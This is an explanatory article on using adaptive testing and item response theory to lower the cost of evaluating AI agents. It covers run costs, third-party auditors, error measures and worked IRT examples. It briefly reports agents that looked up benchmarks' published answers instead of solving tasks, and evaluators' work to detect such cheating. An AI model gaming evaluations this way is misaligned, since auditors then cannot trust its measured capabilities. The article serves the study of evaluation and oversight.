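# Adaptive testing as a way to cut the cost of evaluating AI agents

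## What agent evaluations cost and what auditors need from them

Adaptive testing, a method from educational measurement, chooses each question based on the results so far. An examiner learns almost nothing from asking a strong student easy questions, so an adaptive test moves quickly to questions whose outcome is uncertain. It infers the results on the remaining questions with a statistical model, usually one from the family called item response theory (IRT). The makers of the SAT, the American college admission test, have used IRT to measure students' ability. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) traces the first use of IRT in language processing to 2016, and by 2025 other groups were using it to choose test questions for language models adaptively.

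AI agents are a newer candidate for adaptive testing because running one agent on one benchmark can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Time is also limited, since outside auditors who check AI companies' safety claims often have only days or weeks. An adaptive test would give each agent only the tasks that reveal the most about it. How much this would help depends on which parts of an evaluation cost the most and what the auditor is trying to find out.

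### What happens in an agent run

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when software called a scaffold gives it tools, memory and a working loop. Coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can serve as scaffolds, and so can much simpler programs. The same model may do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so an evaluator always tests a model and scaffold together, and cannot assume that the result holds for the same model in a different scaffold.

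A benchmark is a collection of tasks with rules for scoring them, and each task is one job with a check at the end. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, the agent receives a real issue report from a Python project and has to change the code until it passes a set of automatic tests. The full score is the share of all the benchmark's tasks that the agent passes. In educational testing, a single question or task is called an "item". A trial, or run, is one attempt at one task. Evaluators often pay for several trials per task because agents are inconsistent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results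 on the rest.

A long agent run costs far more than a single answer on a question benchmark, because providers bill by the token (a word or a fragment of one). On a question benchmark, the model reads a question and answers it once, and a program compares the answer with a key. An agent opens files, runs commands, reads the error messages and tries again, and the model processes text at every step. Agents can also get stuck in loops and keep using tokens without making progress.

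### Where the money goes

An evaluation has costs that the evaluator pays once and costs that grow with the number of runs. In rough form:

cost = F + T × R × (m + g)

T is the number of tasks, R the number of trials per task, m the model fees for one run, and g the cost of grading that run. F is the fixed cost, mainly engineering and human baselines.

The most useful public figures for m come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many agents through the same evaluation software. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Their 21,730 runs used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, or about 115,000 tokens and $1.84 per run. Costs vary widely between models. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $15 with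 Claude Opus 4.1. For a million output tokens, the prices were $0.40 and $75. More expensive models did not always score much higher. On one science benchmark, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down the leaderboard's costs by benchmark. The amounts below are model fees for running one agent on every task in a benchmark, mostly with one trial per task.

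| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost per agent | Highest cost per agent | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50-task version) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $3.26 |
| CoreBench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | $66 | $510 | $1.47 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.85 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.92 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | $67 | $625 | $1.03 |
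| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.44 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | $56 | $276 | $0.18 |

The median costs add up to $790 for an agent that takes all seven benchmarks. For an auditor of the most advanced models, the column of highest costs is more relevant. On SWE-bench Verified, a task cost 8 cents with DeepSeek R1 and $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 at its high reasoning setting. For the same benchmark, Ge and colleagues cite an average of $350 to $500 per evaluation from a 2024 paper.

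Repeating each task multiplies these costs. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has 89 tasks and runs each five times, for a total of 445 runs per agent. METR runs each task in its own software suite six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Six trials of the most expensive GAIA evaluation in the table would cost about $17,000.

These prices are for 2025 models, and evaluators have published little about what the models of late 2026 cost to test. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR let six AI models work independently on speeding up the training of a small language model, and allowed spending of up to $10,000. That budget is one indication of the scale, and for a single research task it is far more than $3.26. Costs over time are also hard to extract from past evaluations. The researcher Toby Ord once asked METR for the cost data behind its benchmarking,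 expecting a simple plot of cost against release date, and learned that it was not simple.

Even when automatic tests decide which runs pass, grading has a labor cost because somebody has to check that the passes are genuine. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched the web for a benchmark's published answers instead of solving the task. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several human reviewers then examine. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the measurement depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated attempts to cheat.

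Evaluations also take engineering time. Before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for it, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week, and running the tasks one after another could take weeks. They discovered a leak of test data in one customer-service scaffold only after paying for the evaluations, and had to throw those results out. METR reports that its entire evaluation process typically lasts at least one to two weeks. Its staff first arrange access to the model, choose a scaffold and adjust it on a small practice set. The 1,000 runs should then take about a day, but infrastructure breaks and tasks need repair.

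Human baselines are the other large fixed cost. METR expresses an agent's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take humans. To measure those times, METR contracts skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for human labor in the speed-up experiment, one attempt at an eight-hour task would cost $1,200, and some attempts fail.

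A shorter test reduces only T in the formula. Model fees and the cost of reviewing individual runs fall roughly in proportion, though an adaptive test may pick tasks that are more expensive than average. Engineering and baseline costs don't change, and the evaluator has usually paid for the baselines long before the new agent arrives. Adaptive testing also adds to F, because someone must first use earlier agents' results to estimate how difficult each task is. It may not save much calendar time either. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by running hundreds of virtual machines at once, and a test that waits for one result before choosing the next task loses part of that advantage.

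### Who the auditors are and how they work

Third-party auditors are organizations outside an AI company that test its models or check its claims about safety. METR, the best documented of them, accepts no payment for its risk assessments and model evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have supplied access and tokens. When the developer supplies the tokens, a shorter test reduces model fees mostly for the developer, and the auditor mainly saves staff time. No developer supplies the tokens when METR tests a model without the company's involvement, as it did with DeepSeek's and Qwen's models.

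Auditors are often limited more by time than by cost. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and used five tasks for capability testing. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. METR says that its capacity is limited and that it may skip releases. Its page of measurements lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a measurement.

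Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticizes this practice because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. In the autumn of 2026, the large companies moved partway toward this. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A month earlier, it and other companies had joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promise to work with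 outside auditors or evaluators.

OpenAI followed in November, on narrower terms, with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment evaluations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomed the choice of assessors. He quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information before publication,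 but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and that Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

There will probably be more such auditors, because the pledge under the Accord creates demand for them and funding is growing. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. It also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work and no standard for what evaluators may see.

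Much of an embedded auditor's work is reading training records, talking to staff and probing monitoring systems, which a shorter benchmark does not help with. But an auditor who can follow a model through training has many intermediate versions to test, and repeating a full benchmark on each would be hard to afford.

### Measuring what a shorter test loses

Evaluators can store past results in a response matrix, a table showing which agents passed which tasks. The invented example below has four agents and ten tasks, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. An evaluator could shorten the benchmark to a fixed subset, a list of tasks chosen once and given to every agent. Suppose the subset here is the five even-numbered tasks.

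| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Full score | Short-test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 100% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% | 60% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 80% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 20% |

If the evaluator takes the short-test score as an estimate of the full score, the estimates are off by 10, 10, 20 and 10 percentage points. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of these gaps, 12.5 points. For n agents with full scores yᵢ and estimates ŷᵢ:

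MAE = (1/n) × Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

Adaptive tests use better estimates than a raw pass rate, but the same formula measures their error.

Rank correlation compares only the order. The full benchmark puts the agents in the order A, B, C, D, and the short test in the order A, C, B, D. Spearman's version starts from the difference dᵢ between each agent's two ranks, which is 0 for A and D and 1 for B and C. When there are no ties,

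ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

Kendall's version counts pairs of agents. The short test orders five of the six possible pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. As Ndzomga points out, (τ + 1)/2 is the probability that the short test orders a randomly chosen pair correctly, which here is five in six. In both versions, a value of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

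A test can do well on mean absolute error (MAE) and badly on rank correlation, or the reverse. If every estimate were 15 points too high, the MAE would be 15 but the rank correlation would still be 1. Ndzomga found a similar pattern with real agents, where changing the scaffold degraded score predictions much more than rankings.

### Four questions an auditor may ask

How much error an auditor can tolerate depends on the question. A company choosing between two products needs to know only which agent is better, not by how much. The same is true of an auditor checking whether a new model is more capable than its predecessor. Rank correlation is the right measure for such questions, but it averages over all pairs. A short test may separate strong agents from weak ones perfectly and still fail to rank correctly the two that the auditor cares about, as happens with B and C above.

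An auditor who wants to report the full score needs a small MAE and should also know the largest errors. In the example, the average error is 12.5 points, but one estimate is off by 20. Even if the ranking is good, an auditor who reports the 80% estimate for agent C is publishing a wrong score.

Because an agent either reaches a threshold or doesn't, the same error can be harmless or decisive depending on how close the agent's true score is to the threshold. Suppose a safety policy requires stronger safeguards for agents that score 70% or higher. Agent D is far enough from the threshold that an error of 10 points can't misclassify it. Agent B has reached the threshold, but it scores 60% on the short test and so doesn't get the stronger safeguards. Agent C is below the threshold but gets them anyway because the short test overestimates its score.

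Safety policies seldom define a threshold as a single benchmark score. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR based its review on extensive internal data as well as the published report, so a precise benchmark score would have been one piece of evidence among many.

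The remaining question is whether an agent can do something dangerous at all, and both error measures can mislead on this. No agent in the matrix passes task 9, so the task does not affect their ranking, and the short test leaves it out. Suppose task 9 is to break into a well-defended computer network without help. If a new agent could do this, an evaluator using the short test would not find out. Passing would add ten points to the agent's score on this tiny benchmark and one point on a benchmark of a hundred tasks, but it would matter more to an auditor than all the agent's other results. Tail-risk tasks are tasks like this one, which agents rarely pass and where one pass matters far more than its share of the score.

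Failures are weaker evidence than passes in this situation. To establish that an agent cannot do something, an auditor needs tasks hard enough that the agent fails them, and preferably many. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved, and METR could not set the bound from these tests. METR did conclude that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it needed evidence beyond the 38 tasks to do so.

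Hard tasks are still in short supply. METR warns that its current suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours of human working time, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Adaptive testing chooses among existing tasks, so it does not help an auditor whose hardest tasks are too easy.

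## How an adaptive test estimates ability from few tasks

When two agents take different tasks, their pass rates are not comparable. An agent that passes six of ten hard tasks may well be stronger than one that passes nine of ten easy ones. An adaptive test gives almost every agent a different set of tasks, so it needs another way to score them. Item response theory (IRT) places each agent's ability and each task's difficulty on one scale, and the chance of a pass depends on the gap between the two.

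The method has two phases, which *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu et al.) calls calibration and adaptive testing. In calibration, evaluators estimate the difficulty of every task from the results of earlier agents. In adaptive testing, they hold those difficulties fixed and need far fewer runs, because the new agent's ability is the only number left to estimate.

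### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

The simplest IRT model goes back to the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. If θ is the agent's ability and b the task's difficulty, the probability p of a pass is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. The chance rises to 73% if the ability is one unit higher, 88% at two units and 95% at three, and it falls by the same amounts when ability is below the difficulty. The unit is called a logit, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of a pass by e, or about 2.7. The chance depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so the scale's zero point is a convention. Evaluators usually set it near the average ability of the agents they used for calibration.

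The Rasch model is crude, with only one number per test-taker and one per question, but it predicts results fairly well. Truong and colleagues fitted it to 183 language models and more than 78,000 questions. On results they had held back, it gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one about 83% of the time.

The Rasch model treats all tasks as equally good at separating strong agents from weak ones, and real tasks differ in this. If the hidden tests of a coding task reject some correct solutions, strong agents fail it nearly as often as weak ones, and the result reveals little about ability. The two-parameter model (2PL) therefore gives each task a discrimination a as well as a difficulty:

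p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

An agent whose ability is one logit above a task's difficulty passes 88% of the time if the task's discrimination, a, is 2, but only 62% of the time if a is 0.5. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong labels. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) used the 2PL for safety tests because the questions varied widely in how sharply they separated safer models from less safe ones.

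The 2PL's extra parameter matters most when the test is very short. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) estimated language models' scores on individual benchmarks from small samples of questions. With eight questions, the average error was 8.7 percentage points under the Rasch model and 6.5 under the 2PL. With 128 questions, the errors were 3.5 and 3.4 points.

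Some models add a floor c and a ceiling d to the curve:

p = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

On a multiple-choice test, the floor allows for lucky guesses. An agent is very unlikely to guess a working software patch, but a ceiling below 1 could still be useful, since even a very strong agent will sometimes fail because a tool or server broke. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses this four-parameter version for coding agents.

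### Turning passes and failures into an ability

Suppose an agent has attempted several tasks, and let uᵢ be 1 if it passed task i and 0 if it failed. For any ability θ, the probability of exactly these results is the product

L(θ) = Π pᵢ^uᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − uᵢ)

A computer searches for the θ that makes this product as large as possible. Wright (1988), in *Practical adaptive testing*, gave a hand-calculation shortcut for the Rasch model. Ability is roughly the average difficulty of the attempted tasks plus the natural logarithm of the ratio of passes to failures. If two agents each pass six tasks out of ten, the second term is ln(6/4), or about 0.4, for both. If the average task difficulty was −1 for one agent and 1.5 for the other, their ability estimates are −0.6 and 1.9, despite equal pass rates.

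An agent that has passed every task so far has no finite ability estimate, because a higher ability always makes those passes more probable. An agent that has failed every task has the same problem in the other direction. Recent studies of language models usually deal with this by multiplying L(θ) by a prior, a bell curve of plausible abilities, before finding the maximum. The prior pulls early estimates toward the average and has less influence as results accumulate.

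Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that, for an agent of a given ability, the results on different tasks are independent. Agent benchmarks can violate this assumption. If ten tasks use the same code repository and the scaffold can't install it, the agent fails all ten for the same reason. An evaluator who treats these as ten separate failures will be much too confident in a low estimate of the agent's ability.

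### How much one task can reveal

To choose tasks well, the evaluator has to know before a run how much its result is likely to narrow the estimate. Fisher information measures this, and its formula follows from the 2PL in a few steps. For a single task, the logarithm of the likelihood is

ℓ = u ln p + (1 − u) ln(1 − p)

As θ rises, p rises at the rate a·p(1 − p). Using this to differentiate ℓ with respect to θ gives a slope of a(u − p). A pass therefore pushes the estimate up and a failure pushes it down, and the push is stronger the less expected the result was. Fisher information is the variance of this slope, calculated before the run. Since u is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p), so

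I = a² p(1 − p)

The Rasch model sets a to 1, so the information is p(1 − p). The table compares Rasch tasks with tasks whose discrimination is 2.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a pass, a = 1 | Information, a = 1 | Chance of a pass, a = 2 | Information, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 98% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.01 |

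A task that is too hard for an agent gives as little information as one that is too easy by the same amount. High discrimination quadruples the information from a task whose difficulty equals the agent's ability, but it narrows the range of agents for which the task is useful. When ability and difficulty differ by two logits, the high-discrimination task already gives less information than the Rasch task.

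Information from independent tasks adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is

SE = 1 / √(ΣI)

Krumdick and colleagues point out that this is a lower bound, since no unbiased estimate can have a variance smaller than 1/ΣI. The true error may be larger after only a few tasks.

Under the formula, running a well-matched task a second time adds as much information about ability as running a new task of the same difficulty. For agents, the repeat often adds less. The GPT-5 agent that METR tested often either passed every run of a task or failed every run, and repeating such a task only confirms the first result. An evaluator who wants to measure general ability usually learns more by spending the money on a different task.

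### The loop, worked by hand

An adaptive test repeats the same few steps:

1. Start with an ability estimate, usually 0.
2. Compute the information of every unused task at the current estimate, and pick the task with the most.
3. Run the agent on that task and grade the run.
4. Estimate the ability again from all the results so far.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the budget has run out or the standard error is small enough.

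Take a benchmark of five Rasch tasks with difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With this prior, the best estimate is the θ that satisfies

Σ(uᵢ − pᵢ) = θ

The sum on the left is the number of passes minus the number expected from an agent of ability θ. At the starting estimate of 0, the task of difficulty 0 has the most information. Suppose the agent passes it. The equation becomes 1 − p = θ. The solution is θ = 0.40, because an agent of that ability passes this task 60% of the time. The task of difficulty 1 now has the most information. The agent passes that too, but then fails the task of difficulty 2.

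| Run | Estimate before | Difficulty of chosen task | Information | Result | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | pass | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.23 | pass | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.18 | fail | 0.70 |

At the final estimate of 0.70, the three tasks provide information of 0.22, 0.24 and 0.17. The total is 0.63, which makes the standard error 1.26 logits. The three easiest tasks would have provided only 0.41, for a standard error of 1.56. If the evaluator also ran the two remaining tasks and the agent passed both, as it very probably would, the standard error would fall only to 1.11.

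Three tasks are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the prior strongly affects the result here. It contributes information of 1, as much as four Rasch tasks whose difficulty exactly matches the agent's ability. Without the prior, the same three results would give an ability of 1.80 instead of 0.70. An auditor reading an ability estimate from a very short test should therefore ask which prior was used, especially if the agent is expected to be much stronger than the agents used for calibration.

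The loop also chooses its first tasks using poor estimates of ability. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) reduces this problem by averaging each task's information over all the abilities that are still plausible, instead of computing it only at the best estimate. Even without this averaging, a bad first choice uses up one run but does little lasting damage, because later choices take its result into account.

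The further apart two agents are in ability, the more the choice of tasks should differ between them. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model whose ability rose steadily through 50 stages of training, and computed which questions from the HellaSwag benchmark were most informative at each stage. The most informative questions were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end. An auditor who follows a model through training could see a similar shift, but two versions of an advanced agent would normally be much closer in ability than the first and last stages of the simulation.

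### Why the savings have a ceiling

A Rasch task provides at most 0.25 units of information, which happens when its difficulty matches the agent's ability. A standard error of 0.3 logits requires total information of 1/0.3², or 11.1, and therefore at least 45 tasks. If every task has a discrimination of 2, a perfectly matched task provides 1.00, and 12 such tasks are enough.

| Standard error in logits | Rasch tasks needed | Tasks needed with discrimination 2 |
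|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 45 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.15 | 178 | 45 |

Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Linacre (2006), in *Computer-Adaptive Tests (CAT), Standard Errors and Stopping Rules*, similarly warns educational testers that they need about ten times as many questions to reach a standard error of 0.15 as to reach 0.5.

These numbers are a problem for agent benchmarks, several of which have only about 50 tasks. If those tasks behaved like Rasch tasks, running all of them would normally leave an error larger than 0.3 logits, because most would not match the agent's ability. An adaptive test needs either a larger pool, perhaps drawn from several benchmarks, or tasks that discriminate sharply.

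The effect of a 0.3-logit error in ability on the estimated full score depends on the task pool. Under the Rasch model, the expected full score rises by the average p(1 − p) of all tasks for each logit of ability. In the five-task example, this average is 0.165 at an ability of 0.70, so an error of 0.3 logits changes the score by about 5 percentage points. The error in the score is somewhat smaller if the agent has already run a large part of the benchmark, because those results are known.

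The same average limits how much adaptive choice can save. An evaluator who picks Rasch tasks at random gets the pool's average p(1 − p) from each run, while an adaptive test gets at most 0.25. For the same standard error, the adaptive test can therefore reduce the number of tasks by at most a factor of

0.25 / average p(1 − p)

For the five-task pool the factor is about 1.5. It would be 2 for a pool whose average was 0.125, which is consistent with educational testing, where adaptive tests are typically about half as long as fixed ones of similar precision. The factor is largest when a pool is badly matched to the agent. If the agent had a 95% chance on every task, the average would be under 0.05 and the factor above 5, but an adaptive test could achieve none of that reduction because the pool would contain no harder tasks to choose.

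Reported savings are often much larger than a factor of two, for two reasons that are consistent with the formula. First, tasks in real benchmarks differ in discrimination, and the information a task gives grows with the square of its discrimination. When difficulty matches the agent's ability, one task with a discrimination of 2 gives as much information as 16 tasks with a discrimination of 0.5. A fixed subset can also consist of highly discriminating tasks, so evaluators should measure the benefit of adaptive choice against a well-chosen fixed subset. Second, many studies aim to preserve a ranking, and models whose abilities differ widely can be ranked with quite imprecise estimates.

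A fixed subset of tasks measures an agent less precisely when the agent's ability is far from what the subset's designers expected. *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Weiss, 2011) describes how educational tests with highly discriminating questions of average difficulty measure average students precisely but lose precision for students who are much weaker or stronger. Choosing tasks adaptively therefore helps most when the evaluator has little idea how strong the agent is. An auditor testing the successor to a familiar model can often guess the new model's ability to within about a logit, and a fixed list of hard tasks may then be nearly as precise as an adaptive test.

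### From ability back to the full score

An ability estimate is enough to rank agents, but an auditor may want to report the score on the full benchmark. The pass rate on the chosen tasks is a bad substitute because an adaptive test is designed to select tasks that the agent has an even chance of passing. If the pool is large enough, a weak agent and a strong agent will both pass about half of their tasks. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns that adaptive subsets may no longer represent the full benchmark and that their scores need a correction.

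Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, introduced the correction called performance-IRT, or p-IRT. It keeps the real results for the tasks that the agent has run, and fills in the predicted chance of a pass for each of the others. For a benchmark of N tasks:

p-IRT score = (passes on tasks run + sum of predicted p on the other tasks) / N

In the worked example, the agent passed two of the three tasks it attempted, a raw pass rate of 67%. At an ability of 0.70, its predicted chances of passing the two untested tasks are 84% and 94%, so its p-IRT score is (2 + 0.84 + 0.94)/5, or 76%. If the agent would pass both untested tasks, its full score is 80%, which is much closer to the p-IRT score than to the raw rate. Ignoring the prior raises the ability estimate from 0.70 to 1.80 but the p-IRT score only from 76% to 78%, because the untested tasks are easy for an agent of either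 ability.

The correction fails when the agent does not follow the usual pattern. Suppose the same agent can't do the easiest task. Its full score is then at most 60%, but p-IRT still gives 76% because the adaptive test never ran that task. Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly, and they suggest that changes in architecture or training data might produce such models. They recommend regularly updating the question selection and the IRT parameters with results from newer models.

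Running more tasks of the same kind may not improve the estimated score. If an IRT model consistently overestimates how often agents pass easy tasks, the p-IRT score stays too high until the agent has run a good part of those tasks. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* reports that choosing coding tasks only by how informative they are tends to select tasks that are too hard and too similar, which makes the estimated full score worse. The paper instead groups tasks by difficulty, gives each group a share of the budget in proportion to its size, and chooses the most informative tasks within each group. This makes the ability estimate somewhat less precise but provides observed results across the full range of difficulty.

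Polo and colleagues also proposed a generalized version, gp-IRT, which blends p-IRT with a weighted average of the observed results. The weighted average treats each chosen task as the representative of a group. If a task stands for 8% of the benchmark, its result gets a weight of 8%. The blend is

gp-IRT score = λ × weighted average + (1 − λ) × p-IRT score

The weighted average varies by luck when the subset is small, while p-IRT varies less but may be consistently off. A sensible λ therefore depends on which problem is worse. For representative subsets of n tasks, the formula is

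λ = B² / (V/(4n) + B²)

B is the typical error of the IRT predictions, and V is the variance of a single result. To estimate B, Polo and colleagues fitted an IRT model to half of their past models and measured its error in predicting the scores of the other half. The 4 is a rule of thumb that assumes well-chosen representatives vary less than a random sample. With V at 0.2 and B at 3 percentage points, λ is 0.47 for 50 tasks and 0.78 for 200. If B is 1 point, λ for 50 tasks falls to 0.09, and the estimate relies almost entirely on p-IRT.

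The weighted average only makes sense if the tasks are representative, and the tasks in an adaptive test are not. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026), which tested a data-analysis agent, therefore used gp-IRT for its fixed subsets and plain p-IRT for its adaptive tests. Without the weighted average, nothing in the adaptive estimate compensates for an IRT model that fits badly.

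*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* avoids separate predictions for each task. It fits a curve that converts ability directly into a full score, based on the abilities and scores of earlier agents:

full score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−(c₁θ + c₀)))

The evaluator needs difficulties only for the tasks in the adaptive pool, and can still estimate the score on a larger benchmark such as the full 500-task SWE-bench Verified. But two agents with the same estimated ability always get the same score from the curve, even if one has unusual strengths that show up in its results.

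### Agents with more than one ability

A single number is a poor description of an agent that programs well but gets lost on websites. The multidimensional 2PL gives each agent a list of abilities, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and each task a matching list of discriminations, α₁, α₂ and so on. With β as the task's difficulty term, the chance of a pass is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … − β)))

Suppose an agent has an ability of 1.5 in programming and −0.5 in using websites. It has a 71% chance of completing a programming task with a β of 0.5 and discriminations of 1 for programming and 0.2 for using websites. If the two discriminations are swapped, the task depends mainly on using websites and the chance falls to 33%. In practice, the computer finds the dimensions from patterns in past results, and they may not correspond to named skills.

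With several abilities there is no longer a single standard error to reduce. The evaluator has an information matrix M instead, which records how well the results so far have measured each ability and each combination of abilities. The D-optimal rule picks the task that makes the determinant of this matrix as large as possible, which is the same as shrinking the volume of the region in which the agent's abilities probably lie. *Testlet-Based Multidimensional Adaptive Testing* credits the rule to Segall. If α is a task's list of discriminations written as a column, its run adds p(1 − p)αα′ to M, where α′ is the same list written as a row. The determinant then grows by a factor of 1 + p(1 − p)α′M⁻¹α, so the rule amounts to choosing the task with the highest value of

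p(1 − p) × α′M⁻¹α

The term M⁻¹ raises a task's score if the task measures an ability that is still uncertain. Suppose the evaluator has gathered information of 4 on programming and only 1 on using websites. A programming task with a discrimination of 1.5 and an even chance of a pass scores 0.25 × 2.25/4, or 0.14. A website task with a discrimination of 1 and the same chance of a pass scores 0.25 × 1/1, or 0.25. The test therefore runs the website task next, even though the programming task has the higher discrimination.

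Studies disagree about whether the additional abilities are worth estimating. Hofmann and colleagues tried multidimensional models on question benchmarks, got worse results, and went back to a single ability for each benchmark. Krumdick and colleagues found that one general factor explained almost 70% of the variation in their data, with up to two more factors above the level of chance. In a study by She and Lin, a multidimensional adaptive test that ran 100 of 519 tasks clearly improved on the Rasch version, missing the full score by 1.97 percentage points on average instead of 2.92. But their multidimensional model also allowed tasks to differ in discrimination, which the Rasch model does not, so some of the improvement may have come from that.

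### Information per dollar

All of these rules ignore differences in cost, although one task may cost fifty times as much as another. Krumdick and colleagues divide each question's information by the average number of tokens that earlier models used on it, and choose the question with the highest ratio. For agent tasks, an evaluator could divide by dollars instead. For example, a perfectly matched Rasch task provides 0.25 of information, so if it costs $3, it provides 0.083 per dollar. A less well matched task that provides 0.15 and costs 50 cents provides 0.30 per dollar, so the evaluator should run it first. The evaluator doesn't have to know the new agent's costs in advance. If it costs ten times as much as earlier agents on every task, all the ratios fall by the same factor and the order stays the same.

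To test the idea, Krumdick and colleagues collected the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 questions from 27 benchmarks. They divided the questions into 163 sets by subject or type. In each of 20 random splits, they calibrated on 55 models and tested the other ten. They wanted to predict a new model's score on 112 sets from which it had not answered any questions, which is harder than estimating its score on a single benchmark.

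Their IRT model combined a general ability with several narrower ones. They chose questions using V-optimality, a rule related to D-optimality that minimizes uncertainty in the predictions for the target questions instead of uncertainty about all abilities equally. This suits an evaluator who cares about particular results and doesn't need to measure abilities that none of the target questions require.

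After 16 questions, the predictions missed the true scores by less than 7 percentage points on average. Asking eight times as many questions, 128, only reduced the error to between 5 and 6 points. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because the true scores were themselves estimated from samples of 128 questions per set. An average error of almost 7 points across many subjects is small enough for a rough profile of a model, but too large for deciding whether the model passes a threshold close to its score.

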